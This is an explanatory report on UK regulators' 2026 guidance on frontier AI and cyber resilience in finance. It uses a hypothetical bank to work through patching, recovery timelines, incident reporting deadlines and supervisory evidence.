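AI companies restrict their most capable cyber models because attackers could use the same abilities. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work. The launch partners it named included one bank, JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra more widely in November but vets people who want fuller access for security work.

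Some large UK firms were using frontier AI for defence by the summer. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a forum that the Bank set up in July, where these firms could share their experience. The forum's members are systemically important deposit-takers and FMIs in groups with UK headquarters, together with the FCA, HM Treasury and the NCSC. The harness article came out of its discussions.

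The Bank and the FCA have published what firms learned without naming the firms or the models they used. So the forum's existence doesn't show how many UK banks had access to the strongest models in 2026, or how many had access without the usual safeguards. A firm that could use only a model's public version might have reached different conclusions about how useful the model was.

The Bank of England's FPC listed rapid progress in AI and "differing access to AI capabilities" in the summary of its July report as reasons that cyber and operational risks had increased. Unequal access can hurt even the banks with the best tools. If large banks fix the flaws that are easiest to exploit, criminals may turn to smaller banks and suppliers. A large bank could then lose its fraud screening because a supplier without access to a strong model missed a flaw.

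The Bank estimates that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Suppose Tarn gets access to a closed model three months after its launch and needs two more months to build a harness. With an eight-month gap, Tarn would have three months to find and fix flaws before criminals could download a similar model, but with a four-month gap, they could download one a month before Tarn was ready.

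Tarn can't join the Bank's forum, but it can read the articles. The FCA published its own review partly so that small and medium-sized firms could learn from others. Tarn can prepare its network map, test copies and review process using whichever model it can already buy. Once it gets a better model, building would then take perhaps two weeks instead of two months. Firms in the FCA's review similarly used small, targeted trials to find where checking or repair would get stuck before they expanded.

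Tarn will also get some of the benefit through its suppliers. If Microsoft uses a strong model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, Tarn only needs to install the patch. But nobody else will look for flaws in the program Tarn wrote to approve payments.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*A Mythos moment?* (2026), a short bulletin on frontier AI and cyber risk published by the BIS in July, accepts that frontier AI strengthens both attack and defence, but argues that the costs are asymmetric and may favour attackers. Its views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

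As a rough comparison, an attacker who could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra against 100 banks at the typical cost in AISI's test would spend about $16,800, and might need only one success to make a profit. If each bank spent 120 hours checking the findings from one code review, at £50 an hour, the banks would together spend £600,000 before fixing anything. The attacker also has less need to check for false alarms, because trying an exploit shows whether it works.

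The comparison leaves out several advantages that defenders have. Tarn can give a model its network map and source code, which an outside attacker would have to steal or work out unless the code is open-source. Tarn can also try to trigger each flaw in a test copy without worrying about setting off an alarm. Defenders can share their gains too. One software maker's patch may protect thousands of firms, and attackers who relied on the flaw it fixes have to find another.

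According to *A Mythos moment?*, the medium-term effect on the whole financial system depends on who has access to the best tools and who has the computing power to run them, as well as on economic incentives. Banks have a strong incentive to defend themselves. In the Bank and FCA survey reported by Financial News, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profile within two years.

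Suppliers may have less reason than their customers to pay for AI reviews of their software. A thorough review of Tarn's payroll-file program might cost its maker more than the £9,000 a year that Tarn pays, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on Tarn and the businesses that use the program. Tarn and the maker's other customers could share the cost of the review, which would be cheaper than each preparing for the program to fail.

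The bulletin concludes that it is "essential" for organisations to adopt frontier AI quickly to review code and fix vulnerabilities. That is much stronger than the UK authorities' "should consider". Pinsent Masons reported that more than 100 organisations made a similar appeal in an open letter on 27 August, warning that "status quo security won't be enough". The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, all of which sell AI tools, so the letter is less persuasive than the bulletin.

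The case for quick adoption is strongest for code review, because a mistake wastes an engineer's time but doesn't interrupt a service. Defenders are most likely to have the advantage with software they own and can repair quickly. Attackers probably have the advantage where a flaw stays open for months after it is found, as often happens in old systems and in products from small suppliers. Tarn could use an AI model to review its new website and repair any flaws within a week, but the same model might find 30 flaws in its old payments system, which the bank can't replace for another ten months.

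## Responding to an attack and recovering from it

Tarn needs a plan for a break-in to its old payments system. In the statement, the authorities ask firms to be able to respond to disruption and recover from it "quickly". They set no time limit, so a firm's best guide is its own impact tolerance.

For details, the authorities refer firms to the October 2025 paper on practices, which describes what the regulators saw large firms and FMIs doing. The FCA says the paper adds no requirements. A&O Shearman lists its four headings as response, recovery, disruption at an important supplier, and collective action. Detection, containment and reconnection have no headings of their own, so a firm has to look elsewhere for much of the advice on those steps.

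### Running a reduced service

The most mature firms consider the type of payment, who the users are and how critical the activity is, as well as the value and volume of the payments affected. *Bolstering resilience* (Aslam, 2025) explains that this helps them plan alternatives, such as sending only critical payments or moving to a separate system with less capacity.

Suppose Tarn sends 90,000 payments on an ordinary day and has a standby system that can send 40,000 a day. Using the standby would delay 50,000 payments, the limit Tarn set for itself. On payday, with 160,000 payments to send, it would delay 120,000. Tarn therefore decides in advance that wages and house purchases go first and that transfers between a customer's own accounts can wait.

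The FPC's tolerance for the whole financial system also distinguishes critical payments from the rest. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that critical payments should be complete by the end of the value date, the day the money is due. The FPC prefers firms to restore the service in time. If that is impossible or would threaten financial stability, firms may reduce the harm another way, for example by giving customers an overdraft so they can still buy things. If 20,000 Tarn customers missed their wages, a £200 overdraft for each would mean lending up to £4 million, and it would help only if their cards still worked.

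Firms need to try these workarounds before an emergency. Some participants in the Bank's 2024 stress test had not tested every available way of processing payments, according to Financial Institutions News.

### Detecting and containing the attack

CMORG's June 2026 guidance covers detection in more detail. According to Financial Institutions News, CMORG wants firms to monitor their key systems, train front-line analysts to judge how serious an alert is, and explore automating the first response. Some firms have told the FCA that the NCSC's Early Warning service helped them detect threats sooner and gave them more time to check whether they were exposed.

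Containment means stopping the attacker from spreading through the network. Tarn's staff disconnect the affected servers, lock the stolen accounts and block the connections the attacker uses to send commands. If they close one way in but miss others, the attacker learns that Tarn is watching and may start destroying data. It is usually better to leave the disconnected servers running, because switching them off erases evidence in their memory that might show how the attacker got in.

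### Rebuilding from a clean copy

The October 2025 practices describe four measures for recovery, which work best together:

- **Immutable backups** are copies that nobody can change or delete, like those Tarn keeps of its ledger.
- **Bare metal recovery** means rebuilding a whole system on empty machines, from the operating system upwards, without relying on anything the attacker may have touched. Tarn needs installation files, settings and licence keys that it stores outside its main network.
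- **Prioritisation** means restoring the most important data first. If Tarn has 40 terabytes to restore at two terabytes an hour, the whole job takes 20 hours. Balances and the last three months of transactions come to four terabytes and take two hours, so old statements can wait.
- **A tertiary site** is a third facility, separate enough that an attacker is very unlikely to compromise it along with the live systems.

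Many banks already have two data centres but may still need a third. LCH's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* notes that firms typically designed their recovery systems for physical failures, and that these systems may handle corrupted data less well. If Tarn's two data centres copy each other every few seconds, the second protects it against a fire in the first, but also receives an attacker's changes within seconds.

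Staff then have to check that the restored data is usable, complete and accurate. Tarn compares its total balances with the previous night's figure, adjusted for payments since then. An attacker who moved £500 between customers' accounts would leave that total unchanged, so staff also check individual accounts against the payment system's records.

### Reconnecting with other firms

When Tarn reports an intruder, other banks and the payment system may disconnect from it to protect themselves, which the industry calls technical quarantine. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* mentions a System Integrity Reconnection Framework that firms developed for ending a quarantine. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities, published its own advice on reconnection in 2025.

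Tarn can expect the other firms to ask how the intruder got in, what the bank has closed or replaced, and whether anyone independent has checked the work. They might then accept a few test payments before restoring the full connection. Tarn's managers will want to hurry because their customers are waiting, but if they are wrong that the intruder is gone, other banks' customers could suffer too.

### Telling customers what has happened

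The best self-assessments the regulators saw included a crisis communication plan covering customers, trading partners, regulators and the public. Firms also tested other ways of reaching people in case their systems were down. If Tarn's email and phones run on the network under attack, its managers may be unable to reach staff or the firm's 1.5 million customers.

Tarn therefore keeps a status page with an outside company and a printed list of mobile numbers. It also drafts messages in advance to tell customers which services still work and when to expect the next update. These messages contain no links, because fraudsters will be sending fake messages in Tarn's name on the same day.

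### A recovery that takes 26 hours

Tarn's online savings service lets customers see their savings and move money out. It runs on 30 servers and has an impact tolerance of 24 hours. Suppose an attacker scrambles all 30 servers at midnight and the service stops immediately.

Staff take two hours to detect the attack and four to contain it. Engineers can rebuild five servers at a time, and each round takes two hours, so the six rounds they need take 12 hours. Data checks take another eight hours.

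| Step | Five servers at a time | Ten servers at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Containment | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Rebuilding | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Data checks | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| **Total** | **26 hours** | **20 hours** |

Tarn misses its tolerance by two hours if it rebuilds five servers at a time, but has four hours to spare if it rebuilds ten. Rebuilding ten at a time requires more clean machines, and either more engineers or a program that installs the software automatically. Rebuilding all 30 at once would cut the total recovery time only to 16 hours, because the other steps take 14 hours.

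Those 14 hours are also the least certain part of the plan. SIFMA (2023), a US trade body for securities firms, separates recovery work that takes a fixed time from work that depends on the attack. A firm can learn how long it takes to rebuild a server by practising, but it can't know in advance how long it will need to find and remove an intruder, or to restore data when it doesn't yet know how much is missing. If Tarn's 14 hours overran by 30%, the recovery would take 24.2 hours and miss the tolerance.

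### Infected backups and a lost login system

Suppose the attacker hid a program on Tarn's servers three weeks before the attack, so the immutable backups contain it too. Tarn rebuilds ten servers at a time and finishes at hour 12. At hour 16, halfway through the data checks, an analyst finds the program on the new servers. Engineers start again from an older copy, which takes six hours, and then spend eight hours on checks. The service returns at hour 30, but staff still have to add three weeks of transactions from other records.

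Tarn can reduce this risk by reinstalling programs from their makers' original files and restoring only data from its backups. It can also restore a backup in a sealed test environment every month and search it for malicious programs, though the search may miss one that is well hidden.

Losing the login system can be just as damaging, because engineers can't rebuild anything if they can't log in to the servers. If they need five hours to restore the login system first, the 20-hour recovery takes 25 hours. Tarn keeps a clean copy of the login system in a separate zone and a few emergency passwords in a safe. It also prints the recovery plan, because the only other copy is on a file server the attacker could encrypt.

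The 20 hours also exclude the time needed to reconnect to the payment system. If the system's operator took six hours to accept Tarn's evidence, customers could see their savings from hour 20 but couldn't send them to another bank until hour 26.

Under this pressure, the data checks are the easiest step to cut. SIFMA's *Principles for Data Recovery from a Severe Cyber Scenario* warns that an unsafe, rapid recovery driven by regulatory deadlines could harm investors and perhaps financial stability. SIFMA represents firms that would benefit from looser deadlines, but its point is sound. If Tarn halved its checks and restored the wrong balances, customers could spend money that wasn't theirs, and Tarn would struggle to get it back. The FPC's tolerance also allows for cases where restoring a service would do more harm than keeping it closed. Tarn should agree in advance who can decide to miss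 the tolerance for this reason.

### Less time to decide

A faster attack can lengthen every later step. Suppose an AI-driven attacker reaches 60 servers instead of 30 before Tarn's staff contain the attack. Rebuilding them ten at a time then takes 12 hours, and the total is back to 26 hours even though Tarn has doubled its rebuilding speed.

Tarn can avoid hours of rebuilding by containing the attack a little sooner, but that may mean shutting down a healthy service on incomplete evidence. In its guidance, CMORG asks firms to update their risk appetite (the amount of risk the board is willing to take) to cover trade-offs between resilience and availability explicitly. For Tarn, this means the on-call manager can disconnect the savings service at 2 a.m. without facing criticism if the alarm proves false.

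CMORG says fixes that used to take weeks may have to take days or even hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). While a bank is recovering from an attack, it may also have to patch the flaw the attacker used on hundreds of other machines, often with the same engineers.

### When several firms need help at once

Many recovery plans assume that everyone else is working normally. Tarn pays a specialist company to send investigators within four hours. If that company has ten teams and 40 of its customers call on the same morning, most will have to wait, regardless of their contracts. Tarn should ask the company how many other firms it has promised the same response time, and train some of its own staff to preserve evidence and begin the investigation.

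Suppliers can be attacked too. Over 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to a law firm's summary, *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*. In the October 2025 practices, the regulators describe mature firms that require important suppliers to be as resilient as they are. A firm that can't get that assurance can prepare to switch to another provider or its own systems, work by hand for a while, or restore the service itself if the provider loses its data.

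CMORG has about 25 members, drawn from financial firms, the authorities and the NCSC. It leads the Financial Services Cyber Collaboration Centre (FSCCC), which helps investigate incidents that could affect the whole sector and sends its analysis to firms. If Tarn finds the address its attacker sends commands from, the FSCCC can pass it on, and another bank may discover the same intruder before they do any damage.

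When an incident spreads beyond one firm, the industry can use its Sector Response Framework, which connects decision-makers and specialists across firms and government. They could agree, for example, on which payments to prioritise or in what order to reconnect banks. Tarn can reach the authorities through its usual supervisor.

Coordination can save banks from each investigating the same fault, although it doesn't give them more engineers. In its June guidance, CMORG therefore advises firms to plan for large-scale patching and contingency work across connected systems. According to the FCA, the guidance contains 38 activities and 31 questions for firms to consider. The Bank says that CMORG's guidance and tools are optional and do not amount to supervisory expectations. A small firm could start with the questions and use its weakest answers to choose among the activities.

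### What exercises reveal

In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an imaginary attack. These exercises are cheap and good for working out who decides what, but they don't test computer systems. The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025*, published in April 2026, reports discussions among cyber specialists from up to 140 firms. The specialists found that tests on live systems, or in a sandbox that copies them, exposed problems that tabletop exercises had missed, including problems with network settings and dependencies on firewalls.

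For example, Tarn's managers agree in a meeting that engineers will restore the savings data from the isolated backup store. When the engineers try this in a sandbox, a firewall blocks the transfer because its list of approved machines contains only the old servers. They take three hours to find the cause, a delay that would have extended the recovery from 20 hours to 23 in a real attack.

The firms also said that senior managers who had rehearsed made quicker decisions and communicated more clearly in real incidents. Some found it hard to get those managers to attend exercises, and others struggled to involve suppliers whose contracts didn't require it. Several firms had stopped trying to map everything in detail and instead mapped only the systems behind the most critical parts of their important services. The FCA published these as firms' own accounts, without measurements, so they are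 more useful for ideas than as proof that one kind of exercise shortens recovery.

The Bank runs larger exercises, including SIMEX, which simulates a market-wide crisis every two years. Its voluntary cyber and operational resilience stress test explores how disruption at some firms could threaten financial stability. The 2024 test had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. The suspected attack is probably the most useful preparation for frontier AI, because managers have to decide whether to disconnect before they know what is happening.

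The Bank's description of these two exercises, updated on 21 July 2026, includes no frontier AI scenario. At that time the Bank was still considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS. Without waiting for them, Tarn can adapt a scenario from CMORG's Dynamic Scenario Library so that the attacker has three ways in, the fraud-screening company is also out of service and the outside investigators are busy.

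### What a small firm can take from the practices

The examples in the October 2025 practices come mainly from large, complex firms, though Regulation Tomorrow notes that the regulators think the principles will often apply more widely. An insurance broker with 30 staff can apply them without building a third data centre. It can keep a copy of its customer records with a different provider, under a separate login so that none of its everyday accounts can reach it, and restore that copy onto a spare laptop twice a year.

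Lewis (2025), in *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery*, identifies three subjects for boards to discuss: how sure the firm is that it can stay within its impact tolerances, whether its test scenarios are realistic, and whether it has a clear plan for restoring systems and data. Many small firms don't have to set impact tolerances, but the broker's directors can still ask how many days customers could wait to make a claim. If customers could wait two days and the last restoration took four, the directors know that restoration is too slow.

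The broker probably depends on an outside IT company for most of its recovery. The cheapest way to improve that recovery may be to call the company and ask who would restore the broker's systems, which backup they would use, and how many other customers would come first.

### Incident reporting from March 2027

Firms also have to tell the regulators about a serious incident, often while they are still trying to stop it. In March 2026, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank adopted new reporting rules that take effect on 18 March 2027. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) sets out a single definition of an incident and one online portal, so a bank like Tarn can report to the FCA and the PRA in one submission.

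An operational incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations in one of two ways. It either interrupts a service to somebody outside the firm, or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that person's data. A firm has to report an incident to the FCA if it reasonably believes that the incident poses a risk to at least one of the following:

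- **Consumers**, who could suffer intolerable harm from which they can't easily recover.
- **Safety and soundness**, either the firm's own or that of other firms in the market.
- **The market**, meaning its stability, its integrity or confidence in the UK financial system.

The PRA's reporting thresholds cover the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, the protection of insurance policyholders and, for larger firms, financial stability. The service affected by an incident doesn't have to be an important business service. A theft of customer data can be reportable even if every service keeps running.

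The deadlines depend on the type of firm:

| Firm | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reporting: about 90% of FCA-regulated firms | Within 24 hours of deciding that the incident meets a threshold | None required |
| Enhanced reporting: banks, building societies, larger insurers, exchanges and some others | Within 24 hours of deciding that the incident meets a threshold | An update after each significant change, and a final report within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 at most |
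| Payment service providers | Within 4 hours of first detecting the incident | The same as other enhanced reporting firms |

Firms should report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours at the latest. The standard form has ten required questions. The Bank of England's (2026) separate rules for clearing houses and securities depositories start on the same date.

Some firms wanted numerical thresholds so that everyone would report the same kinds of incident, while others wanted more freedom to use their judgement. The FCA decided that no set of numbers would suit firms of such different sizes, so its *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) gives examples instead, such as a payment company whose customers lose online access for over two hours, affecting more than 10% of both its transactions and its users. The PRA says an incident has probably met the threshold if the firm has escalated it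 to its SMF24 or its board.

In the savings attack, Tarn detects the intruder at hour 2. If managers decide at hour 3 that customers could suffer intolerable harm, the 24-hour reporting deadline falls at hour 27, three hours after the tolerance runs out. But the FCA expects a report before a firm breaches its tolerance, so Tarn would have to report sooner. If the attack also stopped payments, Tarn should plan to meet the four-hour limit, because banks provide payment services too. That limit would expire at hour 6, when staff finished containing the attack.

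Tarn therefore gives the reporting to someone who isn't repairing servers. The PRA makes the chief operating officer (SMF24) responsible for the reporting process but doesn't expect them to approve each report. It also accepts that a firm may need more than 24 hours if the incident takes all its resources.

Until March 2027, firms report material incidents under the existing rules, usually through their supervisor. The FCA reminds firms that they may also have to report a data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

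A planned interruption doesn't count as an incident if it goes as planned, so Tarn can stop payments for three hours to install an urgent patch without filing a report. If the patch fails and payments stay down, it may have to file one. The new process doesn't cover near misses either, but firms have a general duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. An AI-driven attack that Tarn stopped at the first laptop would probably fall under that duty if the method was new. A warning through the FSCCC could also help other banks stop the attack.

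## How binding the statement is and how a firm shows it has acted

The May statement sets no deadlines, unlike the incident reporting rules that start in March 2027. The authorities limit its force further in a footnote. In the version on the FCA's website, they describe the statement as "not intended to introduce new expectations" and write that it "brings together and reinforces existing messages". The footnote is attached to the sentence in which they judge that firms should be "taking active steps".

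No regulator can fine a firm for breaching the statement. The authorities could not have made rules by issuing a statement, because the FCA and the PRA normally have to publish a draft rule, estimate its costs and benefits, and consult the public first. But supervisors can use the statement when they judge whether a firm has followed the rules that do bind it, because the firm has now been warned about the risks.

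### From a warning to a broken rule

A bank must set impact tolerances and test itself against a range of adverse circumstances relevant to its business and risks. The rules let it choose the scenarios.

Suppose a supervisor reads Tarn Bank's self-assessment in January 2027 and finds that Tarn has tested only for a human attacker with one way in. The supervisor might reason in three steps:

1. **The rule:** Tarn must test against circumstances that are relevant to its risks.
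2. **The threat:** The authorities warned in May that AI models could quickly find many vulnerabilities in a firm's systems, and AISI has since published stronger evidence.
3. **The judgement:** A competent bank of Tarn's size would have tested for such an attack within eight months of the warning.

Tarn can dispute the third step, for example if it had booked the test for February or spent the autumn fixing a weakness that an earlier test revealed. It would struggle to argue that it had never thought about the subject.

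Short of a fine, the supervisor can ask Tarn for a plan with dates, require a report from an independent expert at Tarn's expense, or, in a serious case, restrict part of the bank's business until it fixes the problem.

A warning can count against a firm that doesn't act on it. In 2018 the FCA fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million over a cyber attack in which criminals took £2.26 million from customers' accounts in 2016. The FCA relied on a general principle that firms must act with due skill, care and diligence, which doesn't mention cyber security. It said the bank had received a very specific warning about this type of attack and had not properly dealt with it until the attack began. The May statement is much vaguer than that warning, so it would be weaker evidence against a firm. A supplier's notice about a flaw in Tarn's own payments system would be closer to the Tesco case.

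The requests also differ in how closely they relate to a binding rule. Slow patching or an untested recovery plan can easily leave a bank unable to meet its tolerance. The operational resilience rules don't require cyber insurance, though, so a bank that never reviewed its policy would have ignored part of the statement but probably not broken the rules.

No operational resilience rule requires AI-enabled defences, but a firm may need them to comply with one. If Tarn's rehearsals show that its staff respond too slowly to keep payments within the 12-hour limit, it has to find a faster method, and automation may be the only one it can afford.

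### Which firms have to follow which rules

The authorities address the statement to all regulated firms and FMIs, but most firms that the FCA regulates are outside the operational resilience rules.

| Type of firm | Operational resilience rules | Other requirements that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, building societies and the largest investment firms | FCA and PRA | General FCA and PRA rules on risk management |
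| Insurers under the main UK solvency regime | FCA and PRA | The same |
| Payment and e-money institutions | FCA | Legal duty to manage operational and security risks |
| Recognised investment exchanges | FCA | Separate requirements for exchanges' systems |
| Payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories that the Bank supervises | The Bank's own requirements and expectations for FMIs | International standards for FMIs |
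| The largest firms that answer only to the FCA, such as big asset managers | FCA | General FCA rules on systems and controls |
| Other FCA-only firms, such as small brokers and financial advisers | None | FCA principles, general rules on systems and controls, and the Consumer Duty where it applies |
| Credit unions and the smallest insurers | None | General FCA and PRA rules |

A firm outside the operational resilience rules doesn't have to name important business services or set impact tolerances, but it still has to organise its affairs responsibly and manage its risks. Data protection law also requires firms of any size to have appropriate security for personal data.

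The insurance broker with 30 staff is in this position. If a criminal steals its customers' medical histories through a login page without multi-factor authentication, the FCA can't accuse it of missing an impact tolerance. But the FCA could ask whether the broker had adequate controls. It could also apply the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A public warning makes harm easier to foresee, so the May statement is somewhat relevant even to the broker.

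Suppliers that no financial authority regulates have no duties under the statement, so Tarn can make its payroll-software supplier improve only through the contract or by threatening to leave.

### How law firms and the FPC read the statement

The law firms agree that the statement contains no new requirements, but they describe its effect differently. Baker McKenzie calls it a "clear supervisory signal" of how the FCA expects firms to interpret and apply existing rules. Hopkins (2026), writing for DAC Beachcroft in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, describes it as a matter of "recalibrating" existing approaches because attackers have become more capable. The article's headline refers to "heightened expectations", although the authorities say there are no new ones.

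Both descriptions can be right if "expectations" has two meanings. The standard is the same as before, since Tarn must still keep payments within its 12-hour limit. But Tarn may need more servers, more staff and quicker patching to meet it, and most managers would call that a higher expectation. Law firms sell advice on new regulatory demands, so they have some reason to make a statement like this sound important, but their readings of this one are moderate.

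The FPC backed the statement six weeks after it was issued. The Bank of England published the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) on 7 July, the same day as the *Financial Stability Report*. According to MLex, the FPC used that report to tell firms to act on the statement. UK Finance took this as an endorsement of all five areas. It understood the FPC to mean that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, not that the risk itself was new.

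The FPC can give directions and recommendations to the PRA and the FCA, but not orders to a bank, so its endorsement did not change the statement's legal status. The endorsement made the statement harder for a large bank to treat as a routine notice, because the committee responsible for the whole financial system now wanted firms to act on it. The PRA's supervisors are also likely to raise the subject more often.

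### Objections to the statement

#### No deadlines or measures

A firm can't tell from the statement when it has done enough. Patching "more quickly", for example, could mean taking two weeks instead of four, or two hours instead of two days.

One reply is that any number in the statement would soon have been out of date. The NCSC's older guidance allowed five days for updates to internet-facing services, but by December it wanted them within hours. If the authorities had put a five-day limit in the May statement, a slow bank could have cited it in December as permission to wait. AISI's results on its hardest range also changed completely between July and November.

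This is a good argument against a single number for every firm, but it doesn't explain why the authorities didn't ask each firm to set its own, as the operational resilience rules require for impact tolerances. Tarn could decide to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 24 hours and report the results to its board. If it met the target for 18 of 20 flaws in a quarter, the directors could ask about the other two. They could also shorten the target as the threat changed.

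Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, said in November that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like, according to Financial News. This suggests that firms did not find the May statement and the earlier guidance clear enough.

#### The same requests for large and small firms

The statement makes the same twelve requests of an international bank and a 30-person broker. One request is to adopt or at least consider AI-enabled defences.

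Attackers don't necessarily make a distinction either. AISI's $168 of computing would also be a small cost for an attack on the broker, which has no security team to notice one. The authorities also leave room for judgement with phrases such as "where appropriate" and "should consider", so the broker could reasonably let its outside IT company choose any automated defences.

The authorities could still have told small firms where to start. They have shown they can adapt their demands to a firm's size, since the new incident rules let most firms regulated only by the FCA use a short form. A paragraph in the statement might have advised the broker to begin with multi-factor authentication, automatic updates and a tested backup. Without that advice, a small firm may spend its limited time on frontier AI before it has done any of these.

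#### Asking for action without asking for anything new

One objection is that the authorities want firms to spend money but have avoided justifying a new requirement. They did not publish a draft or estimate the costs. If 2,000 firms each spent 40 hours comparing their controls with the statement, at £60 an hour, they would spend £4.8 million before fixing anything, and the fixes would cost far more.

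The authorities can reply that firms have the same duty as before but face a changed threat. This argument works well for requests that follow from an outcome the rules already require. If an attack that once took a week now takes a night, a bank may have to work faster to meet the tolerance it set three years ago. A full consultation would also have taken months, and the FCA and PRA had already consulted on the underlying rules.

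The reply is less convincing for AI-enabled defences, which many firms had never treated as part of operational resilience. The footnote protects firms here. If a supervisor criticised Tarn merely for not buying an AI tool, Tarn could point out that the authorities had asked it only to consider one and had said they were adding nothing new.

#### Too many documents that don't bind anyone

The May statement carries a disclaimer similar to those in the October 2025 practices, CMORG's June guidance, the FCA's review of how firms use frontier AI and the November 2026 AI practices. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA cyber coordination group insights 2025* (2026) reports a similar disclaimer in the discussions with cyber specialists that the FCA published in April.

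That makes six documents in 13 months. A large bank can pay somebody to compare them, but the broker's directors will probably read only one or two. Each document's disclaimer is accurate, but a firm that ignored all six documents would struggle to convince a supervisor that it had kept up with the threat. The authorities' best defence is that they are now trying to put the main points in one place, through the consultation they opened in November.

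### The November 2026 consultation

On 19 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on managing cyber risk and resilience (FCA reference GC26/9). Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026) says the guidance is meant to help firms prepare for attacks and recover from them. The consultation closes on 26 February 2027, so the guidance will not be final before then.

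The regulators propose guidance on how existing rules apply to cyber security, with no new rules. Shepherd reports that they consider it most relevant to dual-regulated firms but also want payment institutions, e-money institutions and UK recognised investment exchanges to read and use it. The operational resilience rules cover a similar list of firms, but they also apply to large asset managers and other big FCA-only firms, which Shepherd does not mention. The broker is outside the main audience, so the guidance may do little to address the objection about small firms.

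The authorities published the November 2026 AI practices on the same day, but the two documents have different status:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | If a firm does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience rules | Binding on the firms they cover | A regulator can take action for a breach |
| GC26/9 | Draft guidance on existing rules | Nothing yet; once it is final, the firm should be able to explain how else it meets the rules |
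| May statement | Joint reminder of existing messages | No breach in itself, but a supervisor can ask why the firm did not respond to the warning |
| October 2025 practices and November 2026 AI practices | Examples, outside the regulators' formal expectations | No breach in itself, but the firm may need a good reason for a weaker approach |
| CMORG guidance | Optional guidance from an industry and public-sector group | No breach in itself |

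Guidance on a rule isn't binding either, but the FCA's general policy is to treat a firm that follows its guidance, in the circumstances the guidance covers, as having complied with the relevant part of the rule. Tarn gets no such protection from following the AI practices or the May statement. It therefore has good reason to respond to the consultation if a passage is unclear, because the final wording could decide a dispute with its supervisor in 2028.

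#### Which requests would become more specific

The regulators' public comments suggest that the guidance would add most to the statement's parts on governance, protection, and response and recovery. The regulators want boards to take responsibility for cyber risk. Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, said regulators need confidence that firms have strong controls and can detect, contain and recover from incidents quickly. Guidance on detection would fill a gap, since none of the May statement's five headings covers it.

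The requests that depend most on AI get their detail instead from the AI practices, which explain exposure management, automatic patching and human oversight of AI tools. The regulators are not consulting on these practices, so guidance will be firmer on long-established controls than on the subjects that led the authorities to issue a statement about frontier AI.

This arrangement makes sense if the regulators expect the AI material to change every few months, because they can replace a set of examples without another consultation. Rathi defended restraint in general, saying, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." The disadvantage is that a bank won't know how much weight its supervisor gives to the examples. Nobody has announced more detailed guidance on insurance, and firms will probably keep making their own decisions about it.

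UK Finance reported in July that the Bank and the PRA planned a consultation on cyber and technology risk. GC26/9 seems to be at least part of that work. Tarn can begin before GC26/9 is final, because the rules it explains already apply.

### Evidence for each of the five areas

Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes insights and observations in relation to operational resilience* (2026) reports that the FCA reviewed the annual self-assessments that firms keep under the operational resilience rules. The review followed the deadline of 31 March 2025, by which firms had to complete enough mapping and testing to stay within their tolerances. Tarn can add its evidence on frontier AI to its self-assessment instead of starting a separate file.

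The table below is this report's own synthesis, not an official checklist. It lists evidence that a supervisor or auditor could reasonably request and, for each item, a sign that the firm may have done little beyond the paperwork.

| Area | Evidence to request | Sign of weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Board minutes that record a decision, the alternatives and the reasons | The board "noted" a presentation and decided nothing |
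| Governance and strategy | A list of end-of-life systems, with an owner and an end date for each accepted risk | The board keeps extending the same dates |
| Governance and strategy | A comparison of the insurance policy with the firm's own attack scenarios | Nobody has checked whether the policy excludes unsupported systems |
| Vulnerabilities | The full history of several urgent flaws, from the first report to the final check | Only the total number of patches |
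| Vulnerabilities | Results of a rehearsal with many urgent patches at once | The plan assumes that flaws arrive one at a time |
| Third parties | A supplier register that links each supplier to the services it supports, and a timed search for one library | Staff need weeks to say which products contain the library |
| Third parties | Dates on which important suppliers delivered their last urgent patches | A questionnaire in which every supplier describes its security as good |
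| Protection | Results of an attempt to reach a critical system from an ordinary employee's account | A policy on access, but no test of it |
| Protection | Tests of automated defences, or a dated record of why the firm decided against them | No sign that anybody considered the question |
| Response and recovery | A timed recovery that includes data checks and reconnection, compared with the impact tolerance | The clock stopped when the servers came back on |
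| Response and recovery | A second test of whatever failed the first time | The same weakness appears in two annual self-assessments |

#### Checking the evidence

An auditor can learn a lot from the dates on a firm's records. If Tarn's records show a failed test in June, a purchase in July and a second test in October, the bank has probably acted on what it learned. If Tarn created every document in the week after the supervisor's request, the auditor should look more closely at the systems themselves.

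An auditor can also recheck a sample of the vulnerabilities that Tarn has marked as fixed. If 5% of them are still open, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one open vulnerability, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Finding one would show that the bank can't rely on its own figures, though not how common the problem is. The auditor should take a separate sample from systems that support important business services, because a random sample could consist mostly of laptops.

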